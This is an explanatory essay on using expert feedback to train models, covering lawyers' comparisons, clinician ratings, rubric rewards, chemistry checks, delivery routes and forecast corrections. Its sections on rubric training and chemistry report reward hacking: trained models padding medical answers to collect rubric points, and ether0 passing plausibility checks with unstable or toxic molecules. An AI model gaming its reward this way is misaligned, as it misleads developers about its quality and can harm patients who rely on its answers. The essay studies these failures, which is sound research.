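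A rubric takes longer to write, but reusing it is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on general instructions, which had an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. Running the judge model cost about $12 for roughly 12,800 scored answers, a count inferred from the run's settings.

### Lawyers comparing and scoring

Yang and colleagues also tested which method ranks answers better. They used 30 tasks from a private collection built by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting questions for jurors or revising a clause in a client's favour. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses with excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and judgment. Then 51 practising lawyers evaluated the responses, alternating from task to task between comparing them and scoring them with an expert-written rubric.

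The lawyers preferred the response from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. With rubrics, the higher-level response got the better score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. After the researchers pooled the judgments on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments explains why the second gap is so much wider. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

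However, the better responses were usually longer. The researchers had returning lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker response had been rewritten to reverse the difference in length. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share, lawyers would have picked the better response only about 56% of the time. This figure may understate the lawyers' ability, because a thorough legal analysis often has to be long.

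The rubrics were also at a disadvantage because Claude's instructions varied qualities, such as nuance and willingness to take a position, that Harvey's rubrics may not have covered. About three-quarters of the time, two responses from different levels earned the same points on a given criterion. A rubric that covered those qualities might have done better, if lawyers can put them into words.

### What clinicians' preferences leave out

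*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, tested whether clinicians' preferences reflect safety. It used data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate medical answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They also gave more than 376,000 ratings on separate criteria, from -2 to +2, where -1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure. The answers came from 13 models and covered 76 specialties.

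For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's choice against the same clinician's ratings. They calculated two rates for each criterion. The safety contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the clinician rated the chosen answer lower on safety than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate also includes comparisons in which the clinician rated the two answers equally.

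| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinician preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Clinicians rated the chosen answer higher on harmlessness in 54% of comparisons, the same in 42% and lower in 4%, so when they saw a difference, they chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is 97%. These percentages may be too high, since a clinician who likes an answer overall may rate it more generously on every criterion.

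Pairs of answers that are equally safe, or equally dangerous, are a bigger problem for training. A clinician may choose one because it is clearer, but a reward model learns only which one the clinician chose.

The researchers next tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. They measured this with pseudo-R², on which 0 means no better than guessing and higher values mean better predictions. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. Whether an answer refused to help or sent the patient to a doctor barely predicted their choices.

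Surface features have a 51.6% share and safety ratings 48.3%, but this split is less informative than it seems. The two scores add up to far more than 0.731, so they mostly predict the same choices. Clinicians rated both clarity and completeness, and completeness involves more than presentation, since an answer that leaves out the danger of correcting acidity too quickly is both incomplete and unsafe.

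The comparison between models is weaker evidence because the models didn't answer the same questions. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, although 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. Of the contributions, 11.5% involved images, such as heart tracings, which only some models could read. Answers about heart tracings failed on accuracy or harmlessness 89.9% of the time, so a model that received many questions about them would look worse.

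Parts of the paper's text also don't match its tables. According to the text, some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but all the leading models have positive averages in the table. The table also lists 12 models, not 13. The conclusion contrasts GPT-OSS-120B with a "more conservative" model that failed only 7.2% of the time, but that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came second in preference. When the researchers divided the answers by length, even the shorter ones failed on harmlessness 22.6% of the time, a higher rate than any model has in the main table.

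Elhassan and colleagues had both votes and ratings from clinicians, so they could correct the votes. They reversed each one in which the clinician had rated the chosen answer lower on harmlessness or accuracy, and this changed the models' ranking. A developer can also keep the criteria separate during training. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical reward model that gives each dimension of quality its own score.

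### How a rubric becomes a training signal

A rubric separates the criteria from the start. For the bicarbonate question, a language model wrote the rubric from the reference answer. The judge model's verdicts are turned into a reward much as in the warfarin example, except that one criterion in this rubric describes a fault and has a negative weight, so meeting it lowers the score. The weighted total is divided by the sum of the positive weights.

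Suppose the model being trained writes three answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours. Answer B is only "about 150 mEq". Answer C covers everything in the reference answer.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 5 | no | yes | yes |
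| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no | no | yes |
| Shows the working, then lowers the dose for safety | 3 | no | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too quickly | -1 | yes | yes | no |
| Reward | | 9/22 = 0.41 | 4/22 = 0.18 | 22/22 = 1.00 |

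The training algorithm then compares answers to the same question. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Gunjal and colleagues used, each answer's advantage is:

advantage = (reward - group average)/group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.34, so the advantages are about -0.35 for A, -1.01 for B and 1.36 for C. Training correctly makes C more likely. But it discourages B almost three times as strongly as A, even though B gives the right dose and A recommends five times too much. If the model hadn't yet learned to write answers like C, the overdose would get the highest reward.

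Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, perhaps because a judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. They used this version to compare several kinds of feedback, training the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
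|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge's rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a human-written rubric added 11 points to the score. Using reference answers to grade the model's answers worked much better than training the model to imitate expert answers, although those two rows also differ in training method. The test favours rubrics because HealthBench itself grades answers with them. The experiment didn't include preferences between pairs of answers.

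### Higher scores, worse answers

Rubric training can also make a model worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with summed rubric scores. On HealthBench, its score on the criteria specific to each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set of criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Physicians had written these to test whether a reply makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

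The trained model wrote 10,900 characters in response to the single sentence "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that a long reply shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor.

The researchers found the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming another item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about a point.

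The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8 when related criteria were grouped and an answer got credit only if it met all the criteria in a group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. That was still well below the untrained model's score. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. A language model, not clinicians, applied the criteria.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with a different model. Three leading models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they judged with the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

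Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is that rubrics tend to describe what is wanted more than what is unwanted. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The split in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics is less lopsided, at 76.1% to 22.5%. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that FrontierFinance's expert rubrics also list many unrequested facts.

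The judge can also give credit wrongly. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of its newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges can give credit even when the answer no longer contains the required information. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their training judge, so some of their gains may come from wrongly given credit.

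### What a rubric did for a finance judge

Krumdick and colleagues' finance rubrics each begin with a pass-or-fail check, so that easy points can't make up for a serious error. A spreadsheet that uses the wrong company filing or fiscal year scores zero, however good the rest is. A similar check on the bicarbonate answers would give zero to any that recommended the full 780 mEq, which would put A below B.

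Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, graded spreadsheets once on a general scale from 0 to 100 and once with the expert-written rubric, one category at a time. The rubric raised the correlation between its scores and the human grades from 0.20 to 0.63. The share of the variation in human grades that its scores could account for therefore rose from about 4% to 40%.

People had graded only 10 of the 25 tasks, so both correlations are uncertain. The comparison also varied more than the rubric. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general scale, and the judge used it to give only one overall score. A good general prompt might have narrowed the gap.

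Even with the rubric, the judge scored too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while the human graders gave it 70.9% on the 10 they graded. Scoring every answer too high by the same amount would do no harm in training, since GRPO subtracts the group average, but it would matter to a bank using the scores to decide whether a spreadsheet is ready for a client.

Designing the tasks for each type of financial model took about 27.5 hours, about as long as grading 11 tasks by hand. A developer who expects to grade hundreds of spreadsheets would soon recover that time by using an automated judge, provided its grades are good enough.

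### Learning the style of a reference answer

Reference answers help a judge, as they did in the legal tests, but they can mislead a model trained with them as the preferred answers in preference pairs. Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers of medical models often build these pairs by labeling the existing reference as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected.

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) examines preference training in models that answer questions about medical images. Each training pair contains a reference answer, marked as preferred, and the model's own answer, marked as rejected. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the models' answers are longer and more explanatory, so a model can tell the two apart by style without identifying the medical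 mistake. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on such pairs, the model copied the length of the references and got better at ranking them above its own answers, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

Suppose a model writes a long, well-organised reply that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate, and the reference answer is one short paragraph recommending 150 mEq. Training on this pair teaches the model to write short paragraphs at least as clearly as it teaches the dose. The Australian legal study had the same problem with refusals until the researchers made the answers similar in length.

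Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues edited the model's own answers. If a model located a shadow in the wrong lung, for example, they changed "right" to "left" and kept the rest of the wording. The corrected answer became the preferred version and the original the rejected one. If the answer was already correct, they added a plausible error to make the rejected version. Training then rewarded only the words that differed.

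To test what each model had learned, the researchers gave correct X-ray reports to three tuned models and recorded which one's probability for the medical words had risen most. The model trained on edits had the largest increase for 59.0% of the reports, compared with 14.0% for the model trained with ordinary DPO. Across several tests on medical images, the new method raised one model's average score from 61.2 to 69.7, while DPO raised it to 64.5. A second model's score rose from 63.2 to 67.4 with the new method but fell slightly with DPO.

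The edits don't account for all of this gain, because the method also trained the models on images with the relevant area blurred out and limited how far they could drift from their earlier behaviour. Without that limit, one score fell by 22 points. The corrections came from existing reference information, so the study didn't measure how well clinicians edit. Edits are also useful only if the expert can find a mistake, which is getting harder in ordinary medical conversations.

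### Asking experts for their reasons

Developers can combine an expert's quick verdict with the reasons for it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure from the investment company Vanguard. The procedure trains a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds the right documents.

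Experts grade about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2 and explain each grade. The developers turn the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning and the important names. Before training, they check that a judge model using the rubric ranks rewrites in the order the experts preferred. The reward combines the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

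The finer scores matter because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight attempts per group, all eight will fail in 43% of groups (0.9⁸). A pass-or-fail reward gives those eight attempts the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A graded reward can still give the closest attempt a higher score. In the experiment, the combined reward produced differences in 44% of groups, against 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward, and search results improved by up to about 6%.

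The researchers ran this experiment on general-knowledge questions, not financial ones. None of the four criteria is specific to finance, so one rubric could serve about 79,000 training questions. At the lawyers' pace of 4.73 minutes per score, grading 100 examples would take about eight hours. A hospital could also reuse a criterion such as "gives a safe starting dose", but a judge model would still need the safe dose for this patient, which is about 150 mEq.

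## Can measured outcomes replace expert opinion in chemistry and logistics?

A rubric about a drug dose still needs someone to say which dose is safe, but in some other fields a measurement can show whether an answer was right. A program can compare a model's prediction about a chemical reaction with what the reaction produced, and a delivery company can record how long a route took. Where such verifiable rewards work well, a developer may need far less expert feedback.

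### What makes a measurement useful

A measurement can replace an expert's opinion in training only if it is quick and inexpensive and captures what matters. Training takes many thousands of scored answers, so slow or expensive measurements are of little use. Measurements that leave out something important can make a model worse, as some medical rubrics did.

Tasks within one field can differ a great deal on these points:

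| Task | When the result arrives | Cost | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a recorded reaction | At once | Almost nothing | Whether the reaction is practical to run |
| Design a new drug | After years | Very high | Little, if the trials are large enough |
| Plan a delivery route | The same day | Almost nothing | How another route would have gone |
| Forecast demand for a product | Within weeks or months | Almost nothing | Sales lost because the shop ran out |
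| Advise a patient | After days or years | High, since someone must follow up | What other advice would have led to |
| Draft a contract | After years, if ever | High | Disputes that the wording prevented |

Chance is another obstacle in medicine. Suppose that 2% of patients on warfarin have a serious bleed if they take ibuprofen for a week, compared with 0.5% if they take paracetamol. A reward based on each patient's outcome would count bad advice to take ibuprofen as a success 98% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 800 patients in each group, and no ethics committee would let half of them receive the bad advice.

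Law has answer keys for questions courts have already decided, such as the length of a prison sentence. But much legal work aims to keep a client out of court, and when it succeeds, there is no ruling to check it against.

### Chemistry that software can check

In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) built ether0 from a general language model with 24 billion parameters, without extra pretraining on chemistry. They first trained it to imitate worked reasoning from another model, then used reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems. The answer to each problem is a molecule or a reaction written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO).

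For most of the training, an answer earned 1 if it was correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The correctness check depended on the problem:

| What decides whether the answer is correct | Example | Approximate share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Software that applies rules or compares structures | Propose a molecule with a given formula | 59% |
| The recorded result of a reaction | Predict the main product | 10% |
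| Another predictive model | Change a molecule so that it dissolves better | 29% |
| A laboratory measurement, as the key to a multiple-choice question | Pick the more toxic compound | 2.5% |

A measured property, such as toxicity, acidity or scent, determines the reward in only about one in 40 of the problems. Narayanan and colleagues call the problems experimentally grounded, which is fair in the sense that they tried to use only molecules that chemists have made.

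Training on these checks used data efficiently. After about 46,000 training examples, ether0 correctly predicted the main product of 70% of new reactions. The Molecular Transformer, an earlier model built only for this task, reached 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, and never exceeded 30% when the researchers retrained it on their smaller set. On molecular design, ether0 also beat four human experts, who could use drawing software but couldn't look anything up.

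On the multiple-choice questions, which rely on laboratory measurements, ether0 did less well, scoring 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1, a general model that is now old. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is because they had far fewer of these questions and because each had only one right answer, which a model can memorise. Many of the open problems have several right answers. For example, a model asked for a molecule with the formula C2H6O can explore different answers and still be right, because both ethanol and dimethyl ether have that formula.

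The rewards also didn't cover conversation, so training removed the original model's ability to hold one. The written reasoning got worse too, with invented chemicals and stray Arabic characters, because the accuracy check covered only the final answer. The researchers used a judge model to remove bad reasoning from the data for the next stage. Cyrillic characters then began to appear, and the researchers filtered them out with a simple text search. Even in a project based on automatic checks, someone had to decide what good reasoning looks like.

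### More than one right route

For some chemical tasks, the recorded answer is only one of many good ones. In retrosynthesis, a chemist works backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a laboratory can buy. Several routes usually work, so a reward that accepts only the recorded one would penalize good alternatives.

*BioMedGPT-Mol* (2025) describes a more flexible reward, which lets the model depart from the recorded route as long as it finds the right purchasable ingredients and its intermediate steps are chemically plausible. The reward builds up in stages, from a readable format to valid chemistry and then to a successful plan. Narayanan and colleagues went further and accepted any purchasable ingredients if the Molecular Transformer predicted that they would react to give the target. This allows new routes, but the reward is only as reliable as the prediction.

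Correct ingredients also don't guarantee a sound explanation. *RetroDFM-R* (2025) therefore combines an automatic check of the ingredients with a second model's assessment of whether the reasoning is chemically sound and leads to the answer given. The reward thus depends partly on judgement again, though a model supplies it instead of a chemist.

Laboratory instructions are even harder to score. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) trains a model to write the steps of an experiment and scores each step separately. A step in the wrong format gets -1, and one of the wrong type, such as heating where the procedure calls for filtering, gets no reward. The paper warns that the model may favour types of step that earn rewards easily, and that a badly chosen length penalty can make its procedures too long or too short. It adds two further rewards to limit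 such problems. A written procedure also records how one chemist chose to do the work, so a reward for matching it is partly a reward for imitating that chemist.

### When the measurement is a prediction

Developers can't synthesise and test every compound a model proposes, so they often use software that predicts the result. A model in training will learn to exploit errors in those predictions. Narayanan and colleagues tried hand-written rules, predictive models and a formula for drug-likeness to check that proposed molecules were plausible, but their model, ether0, learned to pass all of these checks with implausible molecules. When a problem called for a certain number of oxygen atoms, it added peroxides, which are often unstable. To make molecules dissolve better, it added hydrazines, many of which are toxic.

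The researchers fixed this by accepting a molecule only if every ring and every small group of neighbouring atoms in it had already appeared in a known compound. They found this rule essential but admit that it is conservative. It would also reject a useful molecule with a new ring, the kind of discovery some chemists hope for.

Optimisation makes prediction errors worse because it favours overestimates. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 equally soluble molecules, and a predictor estimates the solubility of each with a typical random error of one unit on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of ten. The highest estimate will on average be about 3.2 units too high, so the "best" molecule will look more than 1,000 times as soluble as it is. A predictor that is accurate enough to compare two ordinary molecules can therefore be very misleading about the top result of a large search.

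A check can also be verifiable without measuring the outcome that matters. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) replaces the learned reward model with software that tests whether a molecule is valid, whether it is similar enough to another, and whether its drug-likeness score (QED) is at least 0.9. A program can calculate QED exactly, but the formula is based on the typical properties of existing drugs, and a high score doesn't show that the molecule would treat any disease.

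### Thirty-five chemists and 5,000 pairs

In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to capture what such formulas miss. They asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis to imagine an early search for a drug and choose which of two molecules to follow up. They kept the question vague to get quick, intuitive answers. Over several months, the chemists made more than 5,000 choices.

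The study began with two trial rounds of 220 pairs, the first with nine chemists and the second with 14. Some chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules had obvious faults, so the researchers filtered these out. The chemists agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.32. In the main study, each pair went to one chemist. After every 1,000 answers, a computer picked new pairs about which the current model was most uncertain, so that it could learn more from each answer.

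The researchers then trained a small neural network to score molecules, much as a reward model scores answers. They measured how well the scores predicted the chemists' choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to more than 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising at the end of the data. A perfect result was not possible because chemists sometimes chose differently when they saw the same pair twice.

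### What chemists' preferences add

Choung and colleagues compared the learned scores with many properties that software can calculate from a molecule's structure. No correlation was above about 0.4, so no single property accounted for more than about 16% of the variation in the scores. They conclude that the scores contain information the usual formulas miss. But a combination of properties might explain much more, and some of the remaining variation could be habit or taste.

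The researchers next compared approved drugs and other compounds in development with molecules a computer had generated by combining atoms in every allowed way. The learned scores separated the two groups well and QED did not. But the drugs were much larger than the computer's molecules, and QED tends to fall as molecules get bigger. When the researchers compared only smaller molecules, QED separated the groups too. The learned scores did better than QED on large molecules, those with more than about 30 non-hydrogen atoms.

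*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, an older study, fitted a separate model to each chemist's choices and found that some chemists' intuitions are fairly simple. One relied mainly on size, preferring larger fragments, and another mainly on polarity. A computer can calculate both without expert input. But a quick choice between two drawings probably captures little of the broader judgement described in *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an essay from August 2026. An experienced chemist also considers whether a laboratory can make the compound affordably, how the body will break it down, whether its supposed mechanism makes biological sense and whether the company could patent it.

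Choung and colleagues left the most important question to future work: whether the molecules that chemists prefer do better in the laboratory. Novartis already uses the scores to filter long lists of candidates so that chemists don't have to look at each one, but this doesn't show that the filter keeps the right ones. The scores also become unreliable when pushed too far, as reward models usually do. When the researchers used them to guide a program that designs molecules, they had to stop before the scores became extreme, or the program produced odd and even invalid structures.

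Chemists' preferences seem most useful for weighing measurements against each other. A compound may bind strongly to its target but leave the body too quickly, and no measurement can determine how much binding strength to give up for an extra hour in the blood. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses experts' rankings to learn how they trade off binding strength, affinity for fat, molecular weight and half-life, without requiring them to guess any of these properties from a drawing.

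Comparisons are also useful for testing when there is no single right answer. In *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (2024), nine chemists with PhDs, four from Microsoft and five from drug companies, chose between suggested reactions from different sources. The sources included the recorded reaction and a deliberately poor program, which was used to check whether the chemists were paying attention.

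There is little evidence on preference tuning of language models in chemistry. Choung and colleagues trained a small network that only scores molecules. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* turned 1,000 of their pairs into a test for language models, but testing a model on chemists' choices doesn't show how much training on them would improve it. ether0 and the other recent chemistry models learned mainly from recorded answers and automatic checks. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether another 5,000 comparisons from chemists would make a strong language model better at designing drugs.

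### What delivery drivers knew

In logistics, experts give feedback as they work. A driver who ignores the computer's route in effect marks it as wrong and supplies a correction. The company records the correction anyway, so this feedback costs almost nothing to collect, but most of these records stay inside the company.

Amazon released an unusually large data set for its 2021 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that drivers often departed from the routes Amazon's software planned. Contestants had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make deliveries. The competition drew 2,285 participants, according to the University of Waterloo's *Just Passing Through*, and 48 teams qualified for the final round.

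*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 9,184 routes that Amazon's drivers completed in five American cities in 2018. A typical route had nearly 150 stops and took about eight hours, less than half of it spent driving. Amazon rated the training routes as low, medium or high quality based on delivery problems, productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience of the route. The test used 3,072 high-quality routes.

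The score measured how far a predicted route differed from the driver's, with 0 for a perfect match. The University of Waterloo's *JPT Optimization*, a page by the winning team, compares drivers' routes with the shortest possible ones on 1,107 high-quality examples from the training data:

| Route | Average driving time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 181 minutes | 0.070 |
| Shortest that finishes each zone before starting another | 187 minutes | 0.049 |
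| Shortest that also visits zones in the driver's order | 195 minutes | 0.005 |
| The driver's own route | 204 minutes | 0 |

Amazon defines the zones, which are small areas with about seven stops each on these routes. Drivers spent 23 minutes more on the road than necessary, by Amazon's estimates of travel time. Most of the difference in score came from how they moved between zones.

The drivers' order probably reflects how the van is loaded as well as what they know about the streets. According to the winning team, packages for the same zone probably travel in the same bag. A driver who finishes a zone can fold up the bag and move it out of the way, while the shortest route would have the driver going back and forth between bags. Driving time doesn't include the time spent searching in the van. If Amazon loaded its vans differently, the best order might change, and the old routes would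 become worse training data even though the streets were the same.

The table also suggests that copying drivers completely may be unwise. A route that followed the driver's order of zones but took the shortest path inside each one was about nine minutes faster than the driver's own. The driver's extra minutes may partly reflect real advantages, such as easier parking, and partly ordinary inefficiency. The challenge's score can't separate the two, because it rewards any resemblance to the driver. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) similarly criticizes the challenge for leaving out the cost of the route, one of the industry's main concerns.

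### Working backwards from a choice

Route-planning software normally starts with a known quantity to minimize, such as minutes of driving, and finds the route with the lowest total. Inverse optimization starts with the route someone chose and looks for the quantity that this route would minimize.

Suppose a driver can take one of two routes:

| | Driving time | Returns to a zone already visited |
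|---|---|---|
| Route A | 100 minutes | 8 |
| Route B | 110 minutes | 3 |

The driver takes B. If only driving time mattered, this would waste ten minutes. But suppose each return to an earlier zone costs the driver another w minutes of trouble, such as digging out a bag. Then B is at least as good as A if:

110 + 3w ≤ 100 + 8w

This is true whenever w is at least 2. One choice can't determine the exact value, since 2, 5 and 50 would all explain it. On another day, the same driver takes a 90-minute route with four returns over a 105-minute route with one. That choice makes sense only if 90 + 4w ≤ 105 + w, so w is at most 5. Together, the two choices imply that the driver counts each return as 2 to 5 extra minutes, and the company can use a value in that range to plan routes that nobody has driven yet.

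Real drivers aren't perfectly consistent, so there may be no value of w that explains every choice. The method therefore measures how much worse each choice appears than the best route. With w = 1, route B totals 113 minutes and route A totals 108, so the driver's choice of B appears five minutes worse than the best. The computer adds up these excesses over all the recorded routes and searches for the weights that minimize the total.

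A route with 150 stops has far too many alternatives to list. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, therefore start with a guess at the weights and find the best route under them. If that route beats the driver's, the program adds it to its list of comparisons, adjusts the weights and tries again. One recorded route can therefore supply many comparisons, whereas a rater who picks between two answers supplies one. However, the driver never considered most of those alternatives, and may have passed over some only because they didn't come to mind.

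Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, used the method to learn drivers' preferences for moving from one zone to another. With added penalties for departing from patterns that people had noticed in the data, the method scored 0.0302, which would have come second in the challenge. The winning entry used more traditional optimization. It looked up a similar past route, took rules about the order of zones from it, and searched for a short route that broke as few of those rules as possible.

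Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues mention that about 85% of consecutive stops were in the same zone. That is close to the maximum, because with seven stops in each zone, a driver who always finished a zone before leaving it would stay in the same zone for about six moves in seven, or 86%. Drivers finish zones so regularly that a person can find the rule by looking at a few maps. The order of the zones is much harder to predict, and learning from thousands of routes helps most with that.

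### Reasons that the analyst must suggest

Holani and colleagues' method learns simple rules as well as costs. In a test with artificial data, an imaginary planner tried to earn as much as possible from 15 products at three factories, but never made more than five products at any factory. When the list of possible rules included limits on the number of products, the method found the planner's rule and reproduced new plans almost perfectly. Without those limits on the list, it gave the same weight to all three possible goals, which explained very little.

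On Amazon's routes, the rules concerned groups of neighbouring zones. A model based only on distance scored 0.0633. Learning the costs between zones improved this to 0.0571, and learning the rules as well improved it to 0.0533. That is still much worse than the earlier study's 0.0302, but a dispatcher can read the rules and object to them.

Both experiments depended on someone suggesting the right kinds of rule. If drivers avoid a street because of a dangerous dog, and the analyst's list omits dogs, the method will attribute the detour to some other factor. It may then recommend similar detours in places without a dog. Asking a few drivers why they took certain routes could therefore be more useful than recording thousands of extra trips.

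### When planners overrule the computer

Companies also forecast how much of each product they will sell, usually with software whose forecasts a planner can change. These changes could serve as free expert corrections, but many turn out to be wrong. Companies can check them within weeks, unlike most corrections of a chatbot's answers.

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100, the planner raises this to 130, and the company sells 110. The planner was right that sales would be higher, but the error grew from 10 to 20. A model that learned to prefer 130 to 100 in such cases would forecast worse than the original software.

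Fildes and Goodwin examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007). Planners had changed 75% of them on average, and as many as 91% at a food manufacturer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues later reported in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) that the changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Upward changes were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, probably because planners were too optimistic.

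A larger analysis had similar results. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products. Random changes would make most reasonable forecasts worse, so planners evidently know something useful, but a large share of their changes don't help.

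The size of a change to a forecast matters as well as its direction. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews studies of a British healthcare company, where large changes improved forecasts more often than small ones. Managers there were good at spotting which forecasts needed attention. Other managers in the review had changed forecasts because their colleagues liked smooth-looking curves. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, adds that people may change a forecast to feel that it is theirs or to justify their jobs. Even a planner with a business reason may be using poor information. *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, by Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, notes that much of what other departments tell planners about a promotion has no known predictive value.

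These studies compare a planner's forecast with the software's, which is easy because both are on record. Decisions about what to stock are harder to judge because the company sees only the result of the decision it made. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) addressed this with an experiment at a car parts retailer. Letting merchants overrule the company's data-driven tool made the company's decisions significantly less profitable. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a growing product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so the merchants' knowledge matters more.

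### Which corrections are worth learning from

A developer could use later sales to discard the corrections that made a forecast worse, but some of the remaining corrections would have helped only by luck. If a planner changed 1,000 forecasts at random, a few hundred would improve by chance, and a model trained only on those would learn to imitate guesses. A safer method is to find which kinds of correction help on average, such as large reductions or changes to growing products, and test them on sales from a later period before training on them.

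Recording why planners change a forecast would help too. *Forecasting* reports that planners make fewer needless changes when they have to write down their reasons, and that a ban on small changes also helped. Written reasons could also be used in training. If a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 130 and writes "A competitor's factory has closed", a model can learn when to make a similar correction, which it couldn't learn from the numbers alone.

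*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar rules to a language model that revises the software's forecast in place of a planner. The model can make only certain kinds of change and must support each one with evidence. This could prevent some of the small, unexplained changes that planners make, though a language model may also put too much weight on news of a promotion.

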